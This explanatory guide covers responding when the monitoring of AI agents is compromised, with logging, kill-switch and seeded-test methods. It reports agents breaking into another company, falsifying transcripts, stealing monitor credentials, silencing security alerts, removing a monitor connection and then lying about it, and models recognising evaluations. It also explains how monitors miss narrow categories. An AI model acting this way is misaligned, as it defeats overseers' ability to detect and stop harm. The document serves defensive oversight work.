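# What to do when the monitoring of AI agents has been compromised

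## What the monitoring layer does and how it can be compromised

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools, such as running commands or editing files. AI developers run thousands of agents on their own computers to write software, do research and test new models. They watch these agents through a monitoring layer, which consists of the records of what the agents do, a monitor that evaluates those records, the alerts it sends, and the people who respond. When something interferes with that layer, the developer loses its main means of knowing what its agents are doing and has to assess the damage with tools it no longer trusts. Part of this problem is familiar from computer security, where intruders have long tampered with logs and alarms. It became a practical problem for AI developers in 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems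 and, three months later, disclosed that agents had disabled parts of their own monitoring.

Nobody can yet show in advance that a model will behave well in every task, but developers run agents they do not fully trust because the agents do useful work. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with that improvement, somebody has to read the remaining flags. Developers also run such agents for testing, because they have to turn off some of the usual safeguards to learn the most that a model can do, for instance at breaking into computers.

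AI control means restricting and watching an AI system so that it cannot do serious harm even if it tries. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) discusses it alongside alignment, the attempt to give AI systems human values.

### One action, from record to response

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its invoices go out late. The agent concludes that the customer database is slow to search and runs a command that copies the whole customer table to a second machine.

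The software that runs the agent's commands first adds the agent's reason for the copy, the command and the machine's reply to the transcript, the stored record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. A monitor, usually another AI model with written instructions, then reads this entry and rates how serious it is. Developers try to use a trusted monitor, which is a model or program they rely on to judge an agent's actions because they think it unlikely to work against them. In this case, the monitor should detect that nobody asked for customer data to leave the database.

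Some monitors judge an action before it happens. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a second model can review commands that need special permission and either block them or ask the user. Other monitors judge actions afterwards. AiNews described one at OpenAI that rates each session within 30 minutes of its end, with real-time blocking planned for later. Such a monitor can report that the table was copied, but too late to prevent it.

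If the rating is high enough, the monitor sends an alert. In the technical report on its July incident, OpenAI says it aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and that it pages someone at any hour for the most severe cases. The person who answers opens the transcript and decides whether the copy was a clumsy shortcut or something worse. At OpenAI, that person can end the experiment.

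Staff never see most of the agents' actions. They see only what the monitor passes on, and the monitor receives only what the transcript contains, so a fault early in this chain makes every later step unreliable.

### Four kinds of compromise

A monitor is compromised when its operators can no longer rely on its verdicts because something has interfered with its inputs, its judgement, its alerts or the access to its systems. Any such interference could let the invoice agent's copy go undetected.

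With *false inputs*, the transcript does not match what happened. It shows the agent searching the customer table in place and omits the copy. The monitor rates the entry harmless, which is correct given what it read, so testing its judgement would not reveal the problem.

With *altered judgement*, the transcript is accurate but the monitor misjudges it. For example, another agent tidying the monitor's settings a week earlier may have widened an exemption for temporary files, so that it now covers the copied table. A monitor can also wrongly approve the agent's actions when nobody has changed the monitor. If the company uses the same model as both agent and monitor, and training has taught that model to put finishing the task ahead of staying within bounds, the monitor will probably accept the same excuse the agent did, even without any collusion between them.

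With *lost alerts*, the record and the verdict are intact, but nobody acts on them. The monitor may rate the copy as severe and send a message to a channel that somebody muted during a software upgrade because it was producing too many alerts. Or the message may be the forty-first of the night, and a tired engineer closes it with the rest. The second case involves no tampering, but the practical result is the same, since a lack of response no longer means that nothing happened.

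The last kind is *access to the monitor's own systems*. Suppose the invoice agent, while reading configuration files, finds a credential (a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system) for the server that stores the monitor's rules and old transcripts. The agent may never use it, but the operators can no longer rely on the monitor, because from then on the agent could have caused any of the other three kinds of compromise and edited the evidence afterwards. Access therefore counts as a compromise even if no one has found an altered file.

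### The July 2026 incident and a closer case in October

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a highly persistent research model that it never meant to release. Responders looked into alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. From 8 July, agents reached the internet through flaws in a shared software service and traded findings on an improvised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself,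 and disclosed it on 16 July. Meanwhile, agents turned to OpenAI's own research systems, where a security tool raised an alert on 19 July. Responders began stopping the test runs that day. On 20 July they linked their case to the Hugging Face intrusion and informed the company, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly. It later shut down the research model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

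This was only partly a case of a compromised monitor. Agents falsified parts of some transcripts and gained access to credentials, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, but neither OpenAI nor METR reported that agents had taken over an AI monitor. The monitor that OpenAI now uses to read its agents' reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI believes this monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had already tuned its monitoring techniques on that behaviour when it made the estimate.

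The July incident involved something close to a lost alert, and the failure was human. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know the board existed.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI reported in October. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair disabled automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other incident, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's connection to its monitor so that the result would match a reference version. It then falsely told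 the user that it had not done so. Kovacs's *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Both incidents occurred during internal coding work, and OpenAI did not count them among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

The first of these is clearly a case of lost alerts. The second fits best under access, because the agent's ordinary permission to edit the program also let it edit the part that connected the program to the monitor. Neither agent changed how a monitor judges, so altered judgement is still the only kind with no example from either month. OpenAI said publicly that it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and then read routine coding instructions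 as permission to weaken them. An agent can evidently compromise monitoring without intending to deceive anyone, although the false denial shows how quickly deception can follow.

### Ordinary error and the exposure window

Every monitor makes mistakes, so a mistake alone doesn't show that a monitor has been compromised. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 transcripts for one kind of misconduct. The search found 96 clear cases but missed several others, even though nobody had interfered with it. One of the missed cases was by the agent that had started the main message board. METR attributed the misses mostly to the complexity of the behaviour, much of which took place in background processes.

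Error and compromise differ in where the monitor's misses fall. If a monitor misses one harmful action in ten at random, an agent that attempts five harmful actions will get all five past it about once in 100,000 tries. Real misses cluster more, because a monitor that overlooks something once will tend to overlook it again. But operators can measure such weaknesses with seeded tests, which are cases with a known right answer placed among the real ones, and can allow for what they find. Once something has interfered with the monitor, the misses may fall exactly where an agent needs them, and the error rate measured last month no longer predicts this month's.

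A compromise also casts doubt on the actions the monitor has already cleared. A clearance is evidence that an action was safe only if the monitor would have flagged a harmful one. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that a working monitor catches nine in ten of these. Out of 50,000 actions, 50 are harmful and five get through. If the monitor was catching nothing, all 50 got through, and the operators can't tell from the clearances alone which of these happened. This assumes that agents behave the same whether or not they are monitored, and the number of harmful actions could be higher if they don't.

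The exposure window is the period from the start of a compromise to its end, during which operators cannot assume that anything the monitor cleared is safe. The end is usually easy to date, but the start is much harder. The published date for the agent's removal of the monitor connection in October is the date of discovery, so the window opened earlier. METR had a related problem with the July transcripts. It could not rule out falsification it had missed, because more sophisticated falsification would be harder to detect.

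The doubt also extends beyond the window, because later work builds on what was cleared. Other programs come to depend on code that an agent wrote during those weeks, and a developer may train new models on transcripts from the same period. Earlier activity carried over in this way into the July attack, though that activity had gone unrecognised rather than slipped past a failed monitor. OpenAI found that the research model behind the attack had been trained while agents already had an unintended message board. Training had rewarded unauthorised collaboration, which probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of a new board in July.

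### The incident-response cycle

Computer security has a settled way of organising the work after a break-in, set out in Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The previous edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025), replaces the cycle with six functions. According to the new edition, incidents were fairly rare when NIST drew up the cycle, and teams usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams cannot wait until the end to learn from an incident.

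Three of the six functions are preparation: setting policy and assigning authority (Govern), determining the risks (Identify), and putting safeguards in place (Protect). Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons from any function can be used to improve the others at any time.

Detect means finding possible compromises and analysing them until someone can decide whether to declare an incident. Respond begins with containment, which means limiting what an agent can still reach or change, before anyone fully knows the cause. Responders often also quarantine a suspect model, machine or dataset, keeping it isolated so that it can do no harm and intact so that they can study it. Meanwhile, they need to talk out-of-band, through a channel or system that the suspect agent cannot read or reach. Eradication then removes every foothold, meaning anything left behind that would let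 an agent regain access, such as an account or a stolen key.

Operators can sometimes recover the systems with a rollback, which returns data, systems or models to an earlier state. If that state is in doubt, they need a known-good build, which is a copy of the system made from sources that the suspect agent could not have altered.

Nelson and colleagues recommend watching security tools for signs of tampering, failure or compromise. But theirs is a general guide, and writers on AI doubt that ordinary security practice will be enough. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls conventional safeguards such as firewalls essential but possibly insufficient, and finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher found very little work on what to do once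 an AI system is operating outside human control. After July, OpenAI concluded that the behaviour of agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

An agent doesn't fit the guide's assumptions, first because it is the operator's own system. All seven of NIST's example incidents involve an attacker, and although the guide allows for malicious insiders, its advice in that case is to notify human resources. The operator of an agent has advantages that the victim of an outside attack lacks. It wrote the agent's instructions, can often read the agent's reasoning, and controls the machines the agent runs on. The disadvantage is that people look for attackers outside the organization. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might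 be responsible.

NIST's definition of an incident is also hard to apply to an agent doing its assigned work. It covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", and violations of law or of an organisation's security policies. The agent that removed the monitor connection in October was editing a program it had been told to edit. Whether the removal counts as an incident depends largely on whether the developer had a written rule against agents altering their own monitoring.

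Agents also run in many copies, so stopping one leaves the others running. Copies of the same model are likely to share whatever tendency caused the trouble. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Responders who assume the first misbehaving agent acted alone will probably underestimate the incident.

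Finally, an agent holds credentials that the operator issued. NIST advises organisations to watch for unauthorised use of credentials, which works well against a thief, but an agent's login is legitimate. The agents that built OpenAI's first message board in May used shared credentials that the company had given them for fetching software, and they exploited no flaw. Sharing also makes the responders' job harder, because a credential that many agents use does not identify which of them acted, and revoking it cuts off all of them at once.

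## What has to be in place before a breach

Responders can bring in extra staff or outside experts on the day of a breach, but they cannot improvise a separate way to stop agents, records that agents cannot rewrite, a known-good build of the monitor, backups out of the agents' reach, or an inventory of every running copy. When OpenAI's responders began stopping test runs on 19 July, they had to work with what the company had already built. OpenAI reported in August that it was still developing a tool to find and halt test runs anywhere in the company by type of work, agent or test.

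### Independence from the monitor

Responders need all of these preparations when the monitor has failed, so the preparations are of little use if the same event disables them too. Suppose a monitor misses a serious problem one time in 100, and the mechanism for stopping agents also fails one time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both happen together once in 10,000 times. But if half of each system's failures come from the theft of one credential that gives access to both systems, they fail together about once in 200 times. That is fifty times as often, even though each system still fails only one time in 100.

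Systems can be linked by shared credentials, which are easier to overlook than a shared machine. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's research systems obtained tokens for the service that stores secrets, the service that controls who may log in, and the platform that builds and tests software in that environment. Any safeguard that depended on one of those services was then in doubt, even if it ran on its own machines.

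Shared staff also link the monitor to its backups, partly because an agent often works with the permissions of the engineer it assists. If one engineer looks after both, an agent helping that engineer may be able to change both. The engineer would also have to judge whether their own work had failed.

OpenAI concluded from the events of July that every security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. It also wants extra controls to protect the controls themselves, because it now assumes models may attack them.

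### What each preparation requires

Staff normally stop an agent through the software that runs it. An agent with administrator rights over that software may be able to undo the command, so staff also need a separate way to stop it that acts below the software, such as by cutting the network connection or the power supply. This separate stop needs a login that no agent uses. Gruetzemacher compares such measures to the automatic trading halts on stock exchanges and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors, which people install in advance and can reset quickly. Gruetzemacher recommends these "circuit-breakers" for accidents, but a planned series of escalating measures for an AI system that works against its operators, because such a system would adapt. Responders to a monitor failure won't know at first which case they have, so the circuit-breaker should also work against an agent that resists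 it.

OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when the staff it pages do not answer. That would not help if the monitor never sends an alert. To cover that case, agents would have to stop whenever a separate system stopped receiving proof that the monitor worked, such as correct answers to seeded tests. Developers also need to decide beforehand who may order a stop. In the US, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the July breach when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*.

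Logs have to be kept before a breach because nobody can recreate them later. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, set a minimum: the prompts, the model's outputs, its use of tools, its searches of stored documents, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. Privacy rules favor keeping less. Microsoft notes that AI systems often keep few logs, and only briefly, to protect their users, which leaves investigators with less to examine. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend keeping the logs but treating them as sensitive archives, with strict access controls and a time limit. If that limit is shorter than the exposure window, the earliest evidence will be deleted before anyone looks for it.

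A known-good build has to include the monitor's model, its written instructions, its settings, and the software that connects it to transcripts and alerts. In the October incident where an agent removed a program's connection to its monitor, a copy of the model alone would not have restored monitoring. The developer also needs a way to check that the build is unchanged, and has to keep the means of checking separate from the build. If the build comes from a platform that agents can alter, the platform may reproduce the altered version. Meghnagi and colleagues advise vetting a model for analysing hostile transcripts at the same time, since ordinary models may refuse to analyse them.

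A nightly backup also copies whatever an agent has altered. If the system keeps only the last 14 backups and the compromise began three weeks ago, no clean copy is left. Developers therefore need to keep some older backups too, in storage that can't be erased with the agents' or the monitoring team's credentials.

OpenAI's inventory of running workloads was incomplete. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July, they found and shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from some point in its training, which had seen little use. A list of what staff have launched can also miss what agents launch. On 20 July, for example, responders terminated six groups of programs that models had created. Staff therefore need to check the inventory against a record that agents do not write, such as the bill for computing time.

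### How tamper-evident logging works

The simplest way to protect a record is to send each entry immediately to a machine that agents cannot reach. This requires a reliable connection, which developers often deny to the machines on which they test dangerous abilities. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log for a machine that can contact a trusted machine only occasionally and that an intruder may take over between contacts.

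The design uses two standard tools. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint. Anyone can compute the fingerprint from the data, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from the fingerprint. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a tag that depends on both a message and a secret key, so only someone who holds the key can produce a valid one.

Before the log begins, the logging machine and the trusted machine share a secret key, A₁. To write entry number *j*, with content Dⱼ, the logging machine does the following:

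1. It computes a running fingerprint, Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, Dⱼ). This covers the new entry and, through the previous fingerprint, every entry before it.
2. It computes the tag Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ) and stores it with the entry and the fingerprint.
3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ).
4. It permanently erases the old key, Aⱼ.

The logging machine holds only the current key, so an intruder who steals it cannot forge earlier entries. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The trusted machine still has the first key, A₁, from which it can compute every later key and check every tag. The full design also encrypts each entry so that an intruder cannot read the earlier ones.

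Suppose that the agent from the invoice example takes over the logging machine during entry three, just before the machine erases A₃.

| Entry | What the machine recorded | Key | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent searches the customer table | A₁, already erased | Agent cannot change it undetected |
| 2 | Agent copies the table to a second machine | A₂, already erased | Agent cannot change it undetected |
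| 3 | Agent logs in to the logging machine | A₃, still in memory | Agent can rewrite it with a valid tag |
| 4 | Whatever the agent chooses | A₄, computed from A₃ | Agent can write anything with a valid tag |

To hide the copy in entry two, the agent could try to rewrite the entry, but the new version would need a new tag. Making that tag requires A₂, which the agent cannot derive from A₃. If it deletes only entry two, the running fingerprints no longer match. If it deletes everything from entry two onwards, the log has no valid closing entry, and making one also requires A₂. The trusted machine will detect any of these changes, but only once it receives the log.

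If the agent had arrived a moment later, after the machine erased A₃, entry three would have been safe as well. No cryptography can prevent an agent from deleting log entries, though. Preventing that requires a medium nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or paper. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose.

The trusted machine in this example receives four entries with four valid tags. Investigators who know when the takeover happened can prove that entries one and two are what the logging machine wrote, in that order. But nothing in the log marks the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey concede that an intruder may leave no entry for the real attack, or may log a fake one hours later, so the log cannot by itself show that a machine was uncompromised until a given time. Investigators need other evidence to date the start of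 the exposure window.

The log also doesn't protect against entries that were false when the machine wrote them. If the agent had misled the logging software before the takeover, entry two might falsely record that the agent searched the table in place, and the log would preserve that entry unchanged. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Kelsey himself said that such logs are useful only if the logging machine was still recording events truthfully when it wrote them. The remedy is a second record of the same event from a different place, such as the database's own log of what it sent.

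OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs so that automated graders would not notice cheating. None of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use changed the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read. This is encouraging, though OpenAI may not have observed every attempt.

In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, machines can also exchange fingerprints of their logs at intervals and store the ones they receive. An agent that controls one machine then cannot change log entries from before the last exchange without creating a mismatch with the fingerprints stored on the other machines. This protects less well against agents that work together, as hundreds did in July, because they may control several of the machines meant to check one another.

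### RAND's findings and the plans published since

Developers also need to know when to use these preparations. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues, writing for the research institute RAND, found that governments and other organisations had no common framework for analysing a loss of control over an AI system. Experts did not agree on which abilities could lead to one, how safeguards would affect those abilities, or what the best warning signs were. They also found that thresholds for an emergency response were missing, and that companies' published safety frameworks took no consistent approach to escalation.

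Somani and colleagues found that detecting a problem relied on tests before a model's release and on developers' own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. This is their most worrying finding for a compromised monitor, because the compromise removes the monitoring and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. They recommended that developers set out clear escalation protocols, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

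In November 2025, Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* found no shared, practical understanding of what "loss of control" meant, although the term had already entered a Californian law and a European code of practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has since proposed a graded scale, on which level 5 means that control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work. A developer could plan a response for each level, but would still need a way to determine the level without relying on a monitor that may be compromised.

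In 2025, developers' plans for serious incidents were mostly private. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had escalation thresholds, staff on call, and the ability to withdraw a model version worldwide, which it had used when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai gave the most specific answer. It reported a written emergency plan with a threshold, a named incident commander and a 24/7 duty roster. It also said it had held a full live drill within the past year and tested withdrawing models from internal use.

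In December 2025, Anthropic announced a framework that covers sabotage, loss of control and the company's response to safety incidents. Shortly afterwards, a Californian law began to require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "response plan" differently, to mean what the company does when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. But assessors are meant to consider how likely it is that someone or something will circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards, which is close to considering whether a monitor could be compromised.

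OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a section on handling critical safety incidents, from detection to external reporting. Yet the leaders handling the 5 July incident still had not heard about the May message board. In August, OpenAI announced that it was adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan, with triggers graded by severity.

OpenAI also adopted the clearest threshold in any of these documents. The staff it pages should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This partly closes the gap that Somani and colleagues found, at least within one company. But the 30 minutes begin with an alert, so the rule gives no protection when alerts have stopped. The examples of triggers that OpenAI listed in August did not include interference with monitoring, which its agents carried out in October.

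### An exercise for a compromised monitor

A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which staff talk through an invented incident while a facilitator releases new facts. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants who had no agreed triggers for a national crisis spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Meghnagi and colleagues advise companies to run at least one exercise within the first 90 days of building up their response. They recommend rehearsing an attack through hidden instructions in a document. The team can still trust its monitor in that scenario, so the exercise doesn't test how staff would respond if the monitor were compromised.

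The company from the invoice example could use the following two-hour script for a compromised monitor. The participants are the engineer on call, the heads of security and research, a lawyer, and an executive who can approve a stop.

| Time | Facts released | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A database engineer finds a copy of the customer table on a second machine. The monitor had rated the session harmless. | The team asks the monitor to rate the session again and accepts the answer. |
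| 0:15 | An agent's account changed the monitor's settings nine days ago. The monitor has cleared 6,000 sessions since. | The team discusses this in a chat that agents can read, or still treats the 6,000 sessions as safe. |
| 0:30 | The same account has administrator rights over the ordinary stop command. | Nobody can stop the agents another way within 30 minutes, or the other way needs the same login system. |
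| 1:00 | The inventory lists 398 agents. The computing bill suggests 412. | The team reports that all agents have stopped because everything on the list has. |
| 1:20 | The monitor's nightly backups go back seven days. | The team restores the oldest one, which already contains the altered settings. |
| 1:40 | The agent seems to have changed the settings while tidying up, with no sign that it meant to hide anything. | The team stands down without reviewing the cleared sessions. |

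The last fact is included because a harmless motive does not shorten the exposure window. The monitor still misjudged sessions for nine days, and other agents may have done harm in that time.

At 0:30 the participants should operate the separate stop on a test system while somebody times them, because discussing it will not show whether it works. The facilitator should come from outside the monitoring team and occasionally declare a key person unreachable. In some runs, the monitor should have made an ordinary mistake but not been compromised. Otherwise, staff will learn to stop everything every time.

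Microsoft advises companies to make it safe for staff to raise an alarm, because an unnecessary escalation does little harm compared with what a late one can do. This is sound advice about calling a colleague, but stopping every agent unnecessarily is much more disruptive, so the company should practise telling when to call a colleague and when to stop every agent.

### The cost of independence

Full independence would be expensive. A developer would need a second set of machines, a second login system and a second team, all of them idle most of the time. Covering one post day and night takes about five people. Changes to the monitor would also have to wait for approval from outside the team that runs it, and researchers would lose shared tools that save them time. Google weighs similar drawbacks when it decides how strongly to protect a model's weights. For models that could greatly assist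 cyberattacks, Google judges that the benefits of its higher security levels would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation.

However, a developer that saves this money may face a larger disruption later. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It removed the shared software service from the affected research environment and at first blocked all outgoing network access there. Some of this would have been necessary no matter how well OpenAI had prepared, and one incident is not enough to estimate how often such disruptions will happen. But it does show that weak separation can also slow research at a time the researchers do not choose.

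The preparations also differ greatly in cost. A separate login for the stop mechanism, a log store that agents can add to but not overwrite, and an offline copy of the monitor are all cheap compared with a second team. A developer that can't afford everything should probably start with the records and the stop mechanism, because it can rebuild a monitor, slowly and at some expense, but can't recover evidence that nobody kept.

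A stop also disrupts less work when staff can apply it to one part of the system. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend being able to cut an agent off from a single connected service within minutes, without taking down the whole application. This works well when responders know which agent is at fault. When the monitor is compromised, they often do not know, and they may have to stop far more than turns out to be necessary. It then matters more how quickly staff can restart the agents. Gruetzemacher, writing about national emergencies, argues that officials are more likely to approve a shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable, and the same is probably true of a research director with a deadline.

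No developer can completely separate the monitor from its backups, since both will still belong to one company and often run on one supplier's hardware. How much separation is needed depends on what the agents can do. A small firm whose agents sort invoices could reasonably accept one engineer looking after both the monitor and the backups, provided the logs are kept elsewhere. A developer that tests how well its models break into computers has much less reason to accept that, because its models are the most likely to find whatever the two systems share.

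## How to tell that a monitor can no longer be trusted

When the invoice agent copies the customer table and no alert arrives, the monitor may have classified the copy as harmless, never received the record, or sent a warning to a muted channel. To find out which happened, operators need evidence beyond the monitor's verdicts. They can test the monitor on cases with known answers, run a different monitor on the same activity, compare transcripts with records from other systems, check whether anyone has changed the monitor's files, and investigate when alerts stop without explanation. None of these checks detects all four kinds of compromise, and some rely on systems that may also be untrustworthy.

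### Seeded tests

Staff can measure the monitor's catch rate by placing known harmful transcripts among the real ones. Otherwise, they would have to read real transcripts in bulk to calculate it. If they count a catch only when the alert reaches the person on call, the test can reveal lost alerts as well as changes in the monitor's judgement. It can't reveal whether the monitor is receiving false records of what agents did, because test transcripts bypass the software that records real agents.

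Since one miss proves little, operators can use a sequential test, which turns the series of catches and misses into a running score and raises an alarm when the score gets high enough. Suppose a healthy monitor catches 95% of seeded cases and a degraded one catches 70%. A miss is then six times as likely if the monitor is degraded (30% against 5%), and a catch is about three quarters as likely (70% against 95%). Taking logarithms lets the operators add these ratios instead of multiplying them:

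- each miss adds ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79 to the score
- each catch adds ln(0.70/0.95) = −0.31

The operators set the alarm at a score of ln 1000 = 6.9, where the results are 1,000 times as likely if the monitor is degraded as if it is healthy. A degraded monitor's score rises on average by 0.30 × 1.79 − 0.70 × 0.31 per test (0.324 before rounding), so it reaches 6.9 after about 21 tests. Four misses in a row also set off the alarm. A healthy monitor would miss four given cases in a row only once in 160,000 times.

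A healthy monitor's score falls by about 0.20 per test, and the operators should not let it drop below zero. Without that floor, 1,000 tests of a healthy monitor would take the score to about −200, and if the monitor then degraded, the alarm would not go off for more than 600 further tests. With the floor, a healthy monitor causes a false alarm at most once per 1,000 tests on average.

If one session in 100 is a seeded test, 21 tests take about 2,100 sessions, all of which fall within the exposure window. The alarm is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the monitor is degraded. If the operators had put the chance of degradation at one in 1,000 before the tests, evidence favoring it by 1,000 to one would raise that chance only to about one in two.

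The test is also designed to detect one size of failure. A monitor whose catch rate slips from 95% to 90% lets through twice as many harmful actions, yet its score still falls by about 0.10 per test, so the alarm would hardly ever sound. The score starts to climb only when the catch rate drops below about 85%. Operators who care about smaller failures can set the degraded monitor's assumed catch rate closer to 95%, but they will then need many more tests.

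### What the catch rate depends on

The 95% in this example depends on the test cases as much as on the monitor. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in production. They kept the tasks the same and varied only how they produced the examples of harmful behaviour. The monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23%. They concluded that an evaluation using only basic examples may give false confidence, and that nobody yet has a convincing way to infer performance in real use from such a miss rate.

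Harder seeded cases could also cause false alarms. Suppose the invoice company switches to harder cases, and the same healthy monitor misses 20.8% of them, the highest miss rate that Griffin and colleagues measured with one of their methods. If staff keep 95% as the baseline catch rate, the alarm will sound after about 53 tests on average, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Staff need to measure the baseline on the same kind of cases they will use later. Seeded tests are then good at detecting changes in the monitor, even if the catch rate is a poor measure of how many real harmful actions get through.

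A new agent can also lower the catch rate. In a simulated test environment with weak protection, AISI used a monitor that read only agents' actions. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), 45% of the escape attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which it refused. Nobody had interfered with the monitor, so developers need a new baseline whenever they introduce a new agent. Otherwise, they may mistake a more capable agent for a compromised monitor.

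### Narrow failures and monitors that recognise tests

A monitor's overall catch rate can hide a complete failure on one kind of case. Suppose another agent has widened the exemption for temporary files in the invoice company's monitor, so that it now misses every harmful action that involves a temporary file. If 2% of the seeded tests involve temporary files, the overall catch rate falls only from 95% to about 93%. The alarm stays off because the score keeps falling by 0.16 per test.

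Scoring each category separately would help, since four tests with temporary files would all be misses and would set off the alarm. But if only 2% of tests involve temporary files, it takes about 200 tests to reach four, or 20,000 sessions at the seeding rate above. If no tests involve them, running more of the same tests won't reveal the problem, and an agent that weakened the monitor on purpose would have good reason to choose a category the tests leave out. Staff who find an unexplained change to the monitor's settings should therefore write new tests for whatever the change affects, without waiting for the routine ones.

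A monitor that recognises tests is a harder problem, because it may do well on every category of test and badly on real transcripts. AI models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, 凤凰网 reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

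A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on that suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how large these changes in behaviour were, or whether they made the model look safer. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

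All of these figures come from models tested as agents. A monitor reading another model's transcript may find a seeded case easier or harder to recognise. But developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes, so it would be unwise to assume that monitors can't recognise seeded cases.

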